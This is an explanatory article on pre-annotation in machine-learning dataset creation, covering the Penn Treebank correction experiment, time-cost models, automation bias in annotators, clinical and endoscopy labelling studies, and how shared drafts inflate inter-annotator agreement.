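# How pre-computed annotations change the work of human annotators

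## What pre-annotation is and how it changes the annotator's task

Pre-annotation gives human annotators labels that a machine has already computed, so that they check and correct those labels instead of labelling from scratch. Researchers use it to build datasets for machine learning, where a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as words tagged with their grammatical class, cells marked in a microscope image, or a kidney outlined in a scan. Producing these labels takes skilled annotators a lot of time. If a program already gets most of them right, annotators can use its output as a draft and spend their time on its mistakes.

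Almost any program can supply the draft, and today it is often a large language model. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers candidate labels from a language model and describes the result as a shift from labelling towards auditing. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters assess translations as usual, except that some errors are already marked when they start. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's labels only after recording their own, because the researchers wanted the human judgement to stay independent. This falls outside pre-annotation because the model's labels served only as a second opinion.

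When domain experts correct the draft, the practice is also called expert-algorithm collaboration. *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), a study of expert labels on microscopy slides by Christian Marzahl and colleagues, uses this as an existing name for augmented labelling methods, "also known as expert-algorithm-collaboration". *Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods* (2019), by Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues, uses "crowd-algorithm collaboration" for work in which people correct automatically computed labels, and cites a 2016 paper by Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues with that phrase in its title. Both terms remain in use. For instance, the image-labelling tool *EXACT* supports "crowd- or expert-algorithm collaboration" by importing pre-computed annotations.

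### From labelling to correcting

An annotator working from scratch looks at an item, decides on a label and records it. With pre-annotation, the annotator sees a machine's proposed label before making that decision. The task becomes checking whether the label fits, correcting it if it does not, and searching for anything the machine missed.

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) gives an example from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of American English. One sentence opens with the words "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". A program had tagged "up" as a preposition. The annotator put the cursor on the word and typed the tag for a particle, then corrected the tags for "Battle-tested" and "buck" in the same way. The annotator only had to read the other six opening words.

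Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, divide the annotator's time into reading the draft, which takes about as long whether the draft is good or bad, and replacing wrong tags, which takes longer the more there are. This division leaves out how hard the annotator thinks while reading. The finished dataset doesn't show this either, because a label that someone considered and approved looks the same as one that someone skimmed. Marcus and his co-authors had found that their experienced annotators could proofread already corrected sentence structures at about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed, they caught gross errors but had no time to check, for example, where every prepositional phrase belonged. Fort and Sagot's two annotators said that they concentrated more without a draft, but they also felt that working entirely by hand left more room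 for oversights.

Annotators can keep part of a draft and change the rest. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers FrameNet annotation, a demanding kind of text labelling that records the type of situation a word evokes and the role each phrase plays in that situation. Of the final sets of labels made with a draft, 65.45% were machine proposals that annotators had partly kept and improved, and another 17.5% were sets they had built from scratch.

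### Four kinds of labelling task

How much reading, judging, editing and searching a draft calls for depends on what the project wants labelled.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns a grammatical class to every word, so the text fixes the number of decisions and the annotator doesn't have to search for items to label. The only error a draft can contain is a wrong tag.

When the task is to find objects, such as cells on a slide or names in a text, the annotator also has to notice what the draft lacks. Fort and Sagot cite an earlier study in which annotators favoured the names a machine had already marked and so overlooked names it had missed. They reason that this bias should not arise in part-of-speech tagging. Many tasks involve both finding objects and labelling them. Marzahl and colleagues asked people to find cells in horse lung fluid and grade each cell's iron content from zero to four. Participants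 were much better at restoring missing cells than at correcting inflated grades.

Drawing outlines is different again, because a draft outline of an organ is nearly always partly right. The annotator drags the boundary and must decide when it is close enough, so counting right and wrong labels is a poor way to measure this work.

Some judgements, such as which themes run through a conversation, have several defensible answers. In these cases, a draft can change an annotator's answer without making it wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model moved the overall mix of labels towards the model's own, and checking the labels against an answer key can't show whether that shift was harmful.

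### Measuring accuracy, agreement and overlap

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference labels, which researchers treat as correct. If an annotator tags 50 words and 47 tags match, accuracy is 94%. When the annotator starts from a draft, accuracy alone doesn't show how much the annotator contributed, because the draft may already have been right about most of those words.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, therefore count two kinds of mistake separately. Their annotators saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a proposed figure, and had to say whether the figure was correct. (The researchers had written the figures themselves and presented them as the output of an AI.) Undercorrection is the share of wrong draft labels that the annotator accepts. Overcorrection is the share of right draft labels that the annotator rejects.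 Suppose a draft has 100 labels, 80 of them right:

| | Draft label right (80) | Draft label wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator keeps it | 76 | 8 |
| Annotator changes it | 4 | 12 |

Undercorrection is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and overcorrection is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Accuracy is (76 + 12) / 100, or 88%, if the annotator replaced each of the 12 rejected wrong labels with the right one. Beck and colleagues credit the annotator for rejecting a wrong figure, but a project that needs finished labels must also check that the replacement is right.

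The two rates are shares of different totals, so an annotator whose rates stay the same can improve one draft and make a more accurate one worse. If *a* is the accuracy of the draft, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, the final accuracy is *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*). The annotator in the table raised accuracy from 80% to 88%. With the same rates and a draft that is 95% accurate, this annotator would correct 3 out of every 100 labels and spoil 4.75, lowering accuracy to 93.25%.

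Inter-annotator agreement is how far independent annotators give the same labels, and it needs no reference labels. The simplest measure is the proportion of items on which two people agree, but two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One calls 6 of them abnormal and the other calls 9 abnormal. They agree on 17 recordings, 6 abnormal and 11 normal, so pₒ is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 for "abnormal" plus 0.70 × 0.55 for "normal",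 which comes to 0.52. Kappa is 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69, which means the two doctors disagree about 31% as often as they would by chance.

For outlines the usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which *Frugal Learning Methods for Kidney Segmentation in Non-Contrast MRI* applies to kidneys. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

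If a draft outline covers 900 pixels, the reference outline covers 1,100 and they share 800, Dice is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.8. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical outlines. The formula ignores the background on which both outlines agree, which would otherwise dominate the score in most scans. However, *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* cautions that Dice does not always reflect a serious error at the border, which is the part an annotator edits when correcting a draft.

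### Automation bias and anchoring

Anchoring is a term from psychology for the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a value they have already seen. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, describe people as reasoning relative to the existing value, so they may reach a different answer than they would have without it. This happens whether the value is right or wrong, so an accurate pre-annotation can improve the labels.

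Automation bias is a narrower term for accepting a machine's output when one's own unaided judgement would have been better. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following the machine when it is wrong, as when an annotator accepts a wrong label. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice something because the machine did not flag it, such as a cell that the draft left unmarked. The undercorrection rate counts only errors of commission, because an annotator cannot accept a label that is missing from the draft, so a project that needs annotators to find objects has to count missed objects separately.

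The two terms come from research on automated aids in aviation and similar settings. An aid can raise people's overall performance and still make them worse at the cases it gets wrong. In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses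 out of 100 against 83.68.

The unaided group makes the result convincing, and studies of labelling need one too. A wrong label that survives correction does not by itself prove automation bias, because the annotator might have made the same mistake from scratch. In *WhoSaidIt*, for instance, the language model correctly picked out some examples that human annotators had missed in their first pass, including an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Only a comparison with people who labelled the same items without a draft can separate the effect of the draft from ordinary error.

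Looking less closely at labels that are probably right is not a bias either. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested a display that showed reviewers how uncertain a model was about the position of each box it had drawn around an object. Reviewers who saw the display edited low-uncertainty boxes less often than reviewers who did not. The paper calls this rational if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, and automation bias if they are not.

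Beck and colleagues explain why careful people accept wrong labels by drawing on survey research into dependent verification, in which a checker reviews a code that someone has already given to a respondent's answer. In their account, people save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, give credit to sources they like or trust, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) adds that clear cases greatly outnumber ambiguous ones, so annotators settle into a pace of confirming the proposed class, or lose focus, and keep confirming when a doubtful case arrives.

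### The Penn Treebank comparison

The modern practice owes much to the Penn Treebank project at the University of Pennsylvania, which labelled over 4.5 million words between 1989 and 1992. A program called PARTS, from AT&T Bell Labs, tagged the text first, and annotators corrected its output. PARTS mislabelled 3–5% of words, and converting its tags to the project's own categories added errors on about another 4%, so 7–9% of the tags the annotators received were wrong.

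At the very beginning of the project, Marcus and colleagues tested whether this was a sensible way to work. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took part. The material was eight samples of 2,000 words each from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, and each annotator tagged four samples from scratch and then corrected drafts of the other four. The researchers measured speed, the rate at which pairs of annotators disagreed about a word, and the rate at which each annotator departed from a benchmark version of the texts. The means were as follows, with medians in brackets:

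| | From scratch | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 (42) | 20 (22) |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% (7.2%) | 4.1% (3.6%) |
| Errors against the benchmark | 5.4% (5.7%) | 4.0% (3.4%) |

The researchers concluded that labelling from scratch took about twice as long as correcting, with about twice the disagreement and an error rate about 50% higher. The speed figures directly support the first claim. The other two ratios depend on whether one includes a single text full of chemical and other formulas, which the annotators had no guideline for. With that text included, mean disagreement was 76% higher and the mean error rate 35% higher when labelling from scratch. When the researchers left it out of the correcting figures, disagreement fell to 3.5% and errors to 3.4%, and the medians are consistent with this. Correcting led to less disagreement and fewer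 errors whether or not the text was included.

The design favoured correction in some respects. Every annotator did the correcting last, after practice on four texts, and their training had consisted of 15 hours of correcting and only 6 of tagging from scratch. The benchmark may also have favoured correction. The researchers made it by converting the Brown Corpus's existing tags and then correcting them by hand, and according to Fort and Sagot, the tagger that produced the drafts had been trained on that same corpus. Any peculiarity of Brown tagging that survived in both the draft and the benchmark would have counted in the correctors' favour. Fort and Sagot also point out that the 1993 paper does not report how the tagger's quality affected the corrected labels, or how the annotators' training affected any bias in their corrections. The study had only four annotators and one tagger, so it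 could hardly have measured either effect.

The project used the same method for sentence structure, except that its parser, Fidditch, left a phrase unattached whenever it was unsure of the phrase's role. The annotators therefore spent most of their time attaching these phrases and comparatively little correcting the parser's mistakes.

Pre-annotation spread largely because of this experiment. The corpus became a standard resource almost immediately. In September 1993, Marcus told the project's funders that about half of the papers at that summer's workshop on large text corpora had used its materials. Berzak and colleagues trace the justification for correcting machine output to the 1993 comparison and name German, French and Arabic projects among the many that followed it. They found little prior work on the quality of syntactic labels made this way. In their own comparison, judges tended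 to prefer the labels that had started from a human annotation.

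## Whether correcting is faster than labelling from scratch

In the Penn Treebank comparison, annotators corrected a draft in less than half the time they needed to tag from scratch. Later studies found anything from fourfold gains in speed to no measurable gain, and some annotators were slower with a draft. Fort and Sagot proposed dividing an annotator's time into reading and correcting, and this division explains much of the variation.

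### A simple cost model

Suppose that labelling an item from scratch takes *s* seconds on average. An annotator with a draft spends *r* seconds reading the item and judging the proposed label, and another *c* seconds replacing the label if it is wrong. If *e* is the draft's error rate, the average time per item is

*r* + *e* · *c*

Correcting is faster as long as this is less than *s*. The two methods break even when

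*e* = (*s* − *r*) / *c*

Suppose labelling an item from scratch takes 10 seconds (*s*), checking a pre-computed label takes 4 (*r*), and fixing a wrong one takes another 12 (*c*). Correcting is then faster on average if fewer than (10 − 4) / 12, or 50%, of the labels are wrong. If 40% are wrong, the annotator averages 8.8 seconds per item, which saves a little time. If 10% are wrong, the average is 5.2 seconds, about half as long as from scratch.

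Reading time matters at least as much as the error rate. The table gives the seconds per item for this task and for one where reading takes 8 seconds, because judging a proposed label is almost as hard as choosing one:

| Draft labels wrong | Reading takes 4 seconds | Reading takes 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 14.0 |

In the harder task, break-even falls to about 17%, and even a flawless draft saves only a fifth of the time because somebody still has to read it. Annotators can also cut *r* by reading carelessly, so a time saving means little unless the study measured accuracy as well.

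Searching for objects that the draft missed adds to the correction time. Suppose an image has 20 cells, and an annotator needs 60 seconds to look over the whole image and 10 seconds to label each cell. Labelling from scratch takes 260 seconds. A draft marks 18 of the cells and mislabels a tenth of them. Checking and correcting those 18 takes about 94 seconds, and labelling the two missed cells takes 20. If the annotator still spends 60 seconds looking over the image, the total is 174 seconds, a saving of 33%. An annotator who skips the search finishes in 94 seconds, a saving of 64%, but the two missed cells stay unlabelled. If a study measured only time, the second annotator would appear to be better.

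The model also leaves out the time spent building the program that produces the draft, or adapting it to new material. A project saves time overall only if the time saved per item, multiplied by the number of items, is greater than the time spent on the program.

### Eight taggers and two annotators

Fort and Sagot set out in 2010 to find how good a draft has to be. They trained the same part-of-speech tagger on eight different amounts of text from the Penn Treebank, which gave them eight drafts of varying quality. Ten sentences of their material contained about 207 words, so one can estimate how many wrong tags an annotator would meet in each:

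| Sentences used for training | Accuracy of the draft | Wrong tags in ten sentences (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.5% | 69 |
| 50 | 81.6% | 38 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 28 |
| 500 | 92.1% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 13 |
| 5,000 | 95.8% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 96.2% | 8 |
| 37,990 | 96.4% | 7 |

The two annotators knew some linguistics but had little experience with the Penn Treebank's 36 tags, and only one had done part-of-speech tagging before. They worked in a basic text editor and noted how long each series of ten sentences took. For the main timing test, they corrected 16 series, two from each tagger.

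The experienced annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to tag ten sentences from scratch, and the other annotator needed about 11.5. Both needed about 2.5 minutes when correcting the best draft. The from-scratch times came from different sentences, which the annotators tagged after the timing test, when they had more practice. Learning is therefore unlikely to explain why correcting the draft was faster.

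The draft's accuracy affected annotation speed surprisingly little. Only the worst draft, at 66.5%, made correction significantly slower. The annotators were not significantly faster with a 96.4% accurate draft than with an 81.6% accurate one. Fort and Sagot suggest that, once errors are few enough, correcting them takes much less time than reading the text, so removing more of them hardly changes the total time. If so, hand-labelling about 50 sentences could be enough to train a useful tagger for a language that has none.

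The test was too small to establish that the better drafts were equally fast to correct. Ten sentences from the 81.6% tagger contain about 31 more errors than ten from the best tagger. If each correction takes three seconds, those errors add a minute and a half to a 2.5-minute job, and a comparison with two series per annotator for each tagger could miss a difference of that size. The experiment does support the claim that correcting a mediocre draft is faster than starting from scratch in this kind of work, where typing tags by hand takes up so much of the time.

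Fort and Sagot then tested whether the drafts biased the annotators. Both people tagged 50 sentences from scratch and later corrected drafts of the same sentences. The best tagger supplied the first 25 and the 81.6% tagger the rest. Their accuracy against the Penn Treebank's own tags was:

| | Experienced annotator | Other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 sentences, from scratch | 98.4% | 94.1% |
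| Same sentences, correcting the best draft | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Last 25 sentences, from scratch | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Same sentences, correcting the 81.6% draft | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The weaker annotator improved with either draft, but the experienced one got worse with the poor draft, making about 12 more errors in 523 words, even though this person had already tagged the same sentences well by hand. Fort and Sagot found the errors so obvious that they could explain them only by a lapse in concentration.

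When the experienced annotator corrected the best draft instead of labelling from scratch, accuracy hardly changed, but the errors became less scattered and more systematic. The typical error was to leave a past participle labelled as an adjective, a mistake the tagger tended to make. Correcting therefore saved time but risked more systematic errors. That risk depended on the annotator and the draft, and overall accuracy did not always reveal it.

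### How much time a good draft can save

Drafts have improved since 2010, but even a perfect draft takes *r* seconds to read, so the cost model sets a minimum time per item. A 2008 experiment by Alex and colleagues, which Fort and Sagot describe, comes close to measuring this minimum. Curators read scientific papers and recorded interactions between proteins. Perfect drafts reduced the time this took by a little over a third, and imperfect drafts reduced it by a little under a quarter.

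Emmrich (2025), in *GiesKaNe*, gives more recent figures from a project that labels the grammar of German texts from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. Experienced annotators check about 2,000 machine-tagged words and punctuation marks an hour, against 1,000 from scratch. For phrase structure, which takes more thought, the rate rises from about 350–650 an hour to 500–1,000. These are working estimates based on experience reports and small studies. The from-scratch figure for tagging also dates from the project's first phase, when the annotators had less practice, so the doubling probably overstates how much the machine tags help.

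The German project fits a pattern in which drafts help most when they save typing and least when the annotator still has to think the problem through. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were no faster with a language model's suggestions, as one might expect on a subjective task. But drafts can also speed up difficult work. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) found that suggestions sped up experts labelling texts about diagnostic reasoning. Annotators of Czech syntax, another demanding task, worked about 1.7 times as fast with drafts.

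One reason is that hard items also take longer to label from scratch. Emmrich discusses an experiment by Sapp and colleagues (2023) on two texts in Early New High German (roughly 1350 to 1700). Annotators started from either a neural parser's output or a very simple, rule-based draft. In the text with shorter sentences, averaging 18.6 words, they annotated 352 words an hour with the parser and 392 with the simple draft. In the text with longer sentences, averaging 30.5 words, they again annotated 352 with the parser but only 273 with the simple draft. The parser helped on the longer sentences because building their structure almost by hand was so slow.

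Novices often gain more than experts for the same reason, since an expert who already works quickly from scratch has less time to save. In work on Old East Slavic by Eckhoff and Berdicevskis (2016), which Emmrich also summarises, drafts made experienced annotators between 5.8% and 16.57% faster and inexperienced ones between 14.61% and 32.17% faster. The slower of the two annotators in the 2010 tagging experiment also gained more, and ended up working at the same speed as the other.

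How accurate a draft must be to save time depends on how long reading and correcting take in the task at hand. According to Emmrich, Felt and colleagues (2014) found that drafts at least 70% accurate made annotators 25–35% faster and 5–7% more accurate. That 70% falls within the range of 66.5% to 81.6% where Fort and Sagot located their threshold, but agreement between two linguistic studies doesn't make it a general rule.

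### Clinical and biomedical text

Before researchers can share patient records, someone has to find and remove the names, dates, addresses and other details that identify the patient. Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, timed two annotators doing this on 2,100 pathology reports from Australian hospitals. They divided the reports into three sets of 700. For one set, the first annotator labelled from scratch and the second reviewed the result. For another, both labelled from scratch independently and then resolved their differences. For the remaining set, the first annotator corrected a draft from a rule-based program and the second reviewed the result. The hours were:

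| | From scratch, then review | Both from scratch | Draft corrected, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 24.65 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Second annotator | 4.5 | 19.55 | 7.2 |
| Working together | 8.25 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Total | 37.4 | 55.2 | 27.75 |

With the draft, the work took 27.75 hours, 26% less than the 37.4 hours for labelling and review without it. Comparing it with 55.2 hours instead would put the saving at about half, but much of that difference comes from having two people label everything.

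The first annotator saved almost 14 hours, or 56%, by correcting a draft, but some of the effort moved to a later stage. The reviewer needed 2.7 hours more than when reviewing labels made from scratch, and the joint work took 1.5 hours longer. A study that timed only the person correcting the draft would have reported more than twice the real saving.

Jonnagaddala and colleagues also had to adapt the program to Australian records, which they assumed took minimal time. The draft saved 9.65 hours over 700 reports, so ten hours of adaptation would have cancelled out the saving, though it would hardly matter over 7,000 reports. Despite the time saved, they recommend labelling from scratch followed by review, because they judged the quality to be better.

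Other work on patient records has found less benefit from drafts. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, South, Mowery and colleagues gave each of seven annotators 15 batches of 35 documents, seven batches with machine drafts and eight without. Jonnagaddala and colleagues report that this 2014 study found no significant difference in time or quality. They also cite a French project in which drafts seemed to improve quality but did not reduce total time.

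The design of the 2014 experiment may help explain its result. South and colleagues used a program trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They did not adapt it to their own collection, which covered 40 medical specialties and included some unusual formats, because they wanted to see what a team could expect from unadapted software. The batches with drafts also had a search function that suggested other occurrences of whatever the annotator had just marked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the drafts from that of the search function. All seven annotators had trained with the function switched on, so they had to do without a familiar tool in the comparison batches.

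Results also vary within a single project. In *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012) reported savings of 2.89% to 29.1% of the time per labelled term. The team then ran a larger study of 1,400 clinical trial announcements, *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (2014). According to Emmrich's summary, the drafts in this study made annotators significantly faster without distorting the labels. The annotators were identifying medical terms, and the drafts came from dictionaries, which take little work to build if a suitable list of terms already exists.

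A draft may also cover only part of the job. In *Mining clinical attributes of genomic variants through assisted literature curation in Egas* (Matos, Campos and colleagues, 2016), curators marked genes, diseases and genetic variants in 100 abstracts of medical papers, matched them to database entries, and linked the variants to the genes and diseases. The drafts marked terms but proposed no links between them. Across five curators, an abstract took an average of 219 seconds with a draft and 245 without, a saving of about 11% that was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

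Time per abstract is a slightly unfair measure here, because the curators recorded more terms when they had drafts (23.5 per abstract, against 17.4 without). Time per term fell by 18%, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. That difference was not significant either, which is unsurprising with five people. But the result does show that a draft can lead annotators to work more thoroughly in about the same time, and a project that measures only hours would miss this benefit.

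*The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* reports a similar result. It compared CLEAN, a tool that supplies drafts, with BRAT, an established annotation tool, on 84 clinical notes. Annotators took 7.26 minutes per note in CLEAN and 8.29 in BRAT. This difference was not significant (p = 0.188), but the labels made in CLEAN were significantly more accurate. The tools also differ in their screens and controls, so neither result can be attributed to the drafts alone.

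### Endoscopy video

Video seems well suited to pre-annotation because consecutive frames are similar. Once someone has marked an object in one frame, a program can track it through the next few hundred, and the annotator only has to adjust the boxes that drift.

Krenzer, Makowski and colleagues (2022), in *Fast machine learning annotation in the medical domain*, built FastCAT, a system for annotating video from inside the colon. A gastroenterologist notes where a polyp appears and disappears and draws one box around it. A detection model then proposes boxes for the other frames, and people without specialist training correct them. This cut the specialists' workload by a factor of 20 on average, because they deal with only a few frames.

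To test the correction stage, the researchers had ten non-specialists annotate videos in FastCAT and in CVAT, a widely used annotation tool. The annotators averaged 2.93 seconds per frame in FastCAT and 5.79 in CVAT. On the two videos that already had reference labels, accuracy was about 99% with either tool. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the reference box by at least 70%, so the test would not have detected small differences in how tightly people drew the boxes.

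All ten people were faster in FastCAT, but by different amounts. One went from 4.59 seconds per frame to 1.53, a threefold gain, and another only from 4.04 to 3.24. Krenzer and colleagues note that the model sometimes lost hard-to-see polyps, and the annotators then had to delete its box and draw a new one. Deleting and redrawing a box takes longer than drawing it from scratch.

Like the comparison of CLEAN and BRAT, this one is between two different tools. CVAT has its own features for speeding up video work, and the programs differ in many other ways. The twofold gain shows what a purpose-built system can do for a repetitive task, but measuring how much of it came from the drafts would require testing FastCAT with the model switched off.

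### Learning effects and null results

People get faster as they learn a task, and this can easily hide the effect of a draft or be mistaken for it. If everyone labels from scratch first and corrects drafts later, as in the Penn Treebank comparison, practice makes the drafts seem to save more time than they do. The reverse order makes them seem to save less.

The clearest example is an experiment in *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, 2009). Six people did FrameNet annotation on 360 sentences containing verbs such as "rush" and "look". For each verb, they chose the type of situation, or frame, and then marked the roles. They annotated one batch from scratch, one with draft labels from an existing program, and one with a better draft that the researchers made by adding errors to the correct labels. About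 two thirds of the program's labels were correct, compared with about nine in ten in the better draft.

An earlier pilot had warned the researchers about practice. In it, speed had depended largely on the order of the texts and on their difficulty, because FrameNet has more than 825 frames and annotators work faster once they have met a frame before. In the main experiment they therefore limited the material to six verbs, gave everyone 240 practice sentences, and had three pairs of annotators meet the conditions in three different orders. The times in minutes were:

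| Annotator | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 (no draft) | 61 (improved) | 65 (program) |
| 3 | 168 (no draft) | 94 (improved) | 117 (program) |
| 2 | 135 (program) | 103 (no draft) | 69 (improved) |
| 4 | 80 (program) | 59 (no draft) | 52 (improved) |
| 5 | 170 (improved) | 105 (program) | 105 (no draft) |
| 6 | 124 (improved) | 125 (program) | 135 (no draft) |

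Annotators averaged 107.5 minutes per batch without a draft, 104.5 with the program's draft and 95 with the improved draft. They averaged 125 minutes on the first batch and 91 on each of the others, so practice saved about 34 minutes, while the best draft saved 12.5. Annotator 5, for example, was much slower with the improved draft than without any, but had the improved draft in the first batch.

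Each condition appeared equally often in each position, so practice did not favour any of them on average. But practice and differences between annotators made the times vary a great deal. Without a draft, for example, annotator 3 took almost three times as long as annotator 4. With so much variation and only six annotators, the researchers could not show a significant effect of the drafts on time, even though five of the six were faster with the improved draft than without one.

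There may also have been little time to save. The drafts covered only the choice of frame, which takes one selection from a menu, while the recorded times also included marking the roles. Rehbein and colleagues point out that an annotator has to work out the right frame whether choosing it or verifying it. In the cost model, *r* is close to *s* for this task.

A study of speed can be almost impossible to interpret if every annotator goes through the conditions in the same order. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016) studied whether students with some knowledge of chemistry could record drug interactions described in official product information. The one expert and three students who finished the study all worked first without help, then with drug names already marked, then with drug names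 and interactions marked, and finally without help again.

The participants estimated their own times, and the study reports these in bands, such as one to three hours, that are too broad to show a saving of 20% or 30%. One student needed more than five hours for the stage with the fullest drafts. The last, unaided stage was meant to reveal any learning effect, but the researchers did not collect times for it, so it can't show whether the participants had become faster.

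Accuracy was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of an annotator's marks that are right with the share of true interactions the annotator found. Scores fell from 0.74–0.80 in the first stage to 0.53–0.59 with the fullest drafts. The drafts may not have caused this drop, because scores recovered only to 0.53–0.70 in the last stage, which had no drafts. The program's own score was also lower in the later stages, so the later texts may have been harder.

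In an experiment on political news, six experienced annotators (two senior researchers and four student assistants) looked for political claims in German newspaper articles about migration and assigned each claim to a category. Over two days and four rounds, two groups of three took turns working with and without a program's suggestions. The median time per passage was about 10% lower with suggestions (35.6 seconds, compared with 39.9 without), but this gain became uncertain once the analysis took account of who did the work.

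Most of the gain in speed came from two of the six annotators. Two others worked at about the same speed with or without the suggestions, and the remaining two were slightly slower with them. Everyone still had to read each article in full, so the suggestions could save only the time spent marking and classifying.

The researchers then estimated that the suggestions saved 39 seconds per article, after accounting for the number of claims found, the length of the article and the annotator's seniority. This saving was statistically significant. When they also allowed for stable differences between the six people and for improvement from round to round, the estimate was 42 seconds and no longer significant. It lost significance because its standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, had grown from 19 seconds to 32. By the usual calculation, the data are compatible with anything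 from a saving of about 106 seconds per article to a loss of about 21. The effect of practice was much easier to detect. Annotators needed about 30 seconds less per article in each successive round.

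## What agreement means when annotators start from the same draft

Projects also use drafts to make their labels more consistent. In the Penn Treebank comparison, annotators disagreed less when they corrected a draft than when they tagged from scratch. Among the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, full consensus rose from 8% to 38%. High agreement, which dataset papers often present as a sign of good labels, is only such a sign if the annotators worked separately. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that different observers repeat the labelling while "working independently of each other". Two people who correct the same draft labels, or adjust the same draft outline of an organ, do not meet this condition, even if they never speak.

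### How a shared draft raises agreement

Suppose two annotators working from scratch would agree with each other on a proportion *p* of the items, and each would agree with the draft on a proportion *q*. When both see the draft, each annotator adopts its label with probability *a* on each item and otherwise judges the item as if the draft were not there.

| What the annotators do | How often | How often they then agree |
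|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the draft label | *a*² | 1 |
| One adopts it, the other judges alone | 2*a*(1 − *a*) | *q* |
| Both judge alone | (1 − *a*)² | *p* |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

agreement = *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*q* + (1 − *a*)²*p*

If *a* is 0.5 and *p* and *q* are both 0.7, this comes to 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.175, or 77.5%. Agreement has risen from 70% although neither annotator has become better at the task. Whenever *p* and *q* are equal, agreement rises by *a*²(1 − *p*), which is never negative.

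The formula has no term for the correct label, so the rise is the same whether the draft is right or wrong. Take 100 items. On 55 of them, both annotators would have chosen the draft's label anyway. On 15, only the first would have chosen something else, and on another 15, only the second would have. On the last 15, both would have chosen the same alternative. Each annotator therefore matches the draft on 70 items, and they match each other on 70. The table shows what happens with *a* at 0.5 if the draft is right throughout, and if it is right only on the first 55 items and the annotators' alternatives are right on the rest:

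| | Draft right on all 100 | Draft right on 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from scratch | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy with the draft | 85% | 70% |
| Agreement from scratch | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the draft | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Someone who saw only the agreement figures could not tell a draft that added 15 points of accuracy from one that removed 15.

A draft can also lower agreement. Working from scratch, the annotators would have agreed on all of the last 15 items. With the draft, one of them sometimes adopts its label while the other does not, so they agree only half the time. Berzak and colleagues warn of this "spurious disagreement" as well as of spurious agreement. With *a* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.7, agreement falls overall if *q* is below 0.55. But at the same *p*, if annotators adopt more than about 82% of the draft labels, agreement rises even if they would never have chosen those labels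 from scratch.

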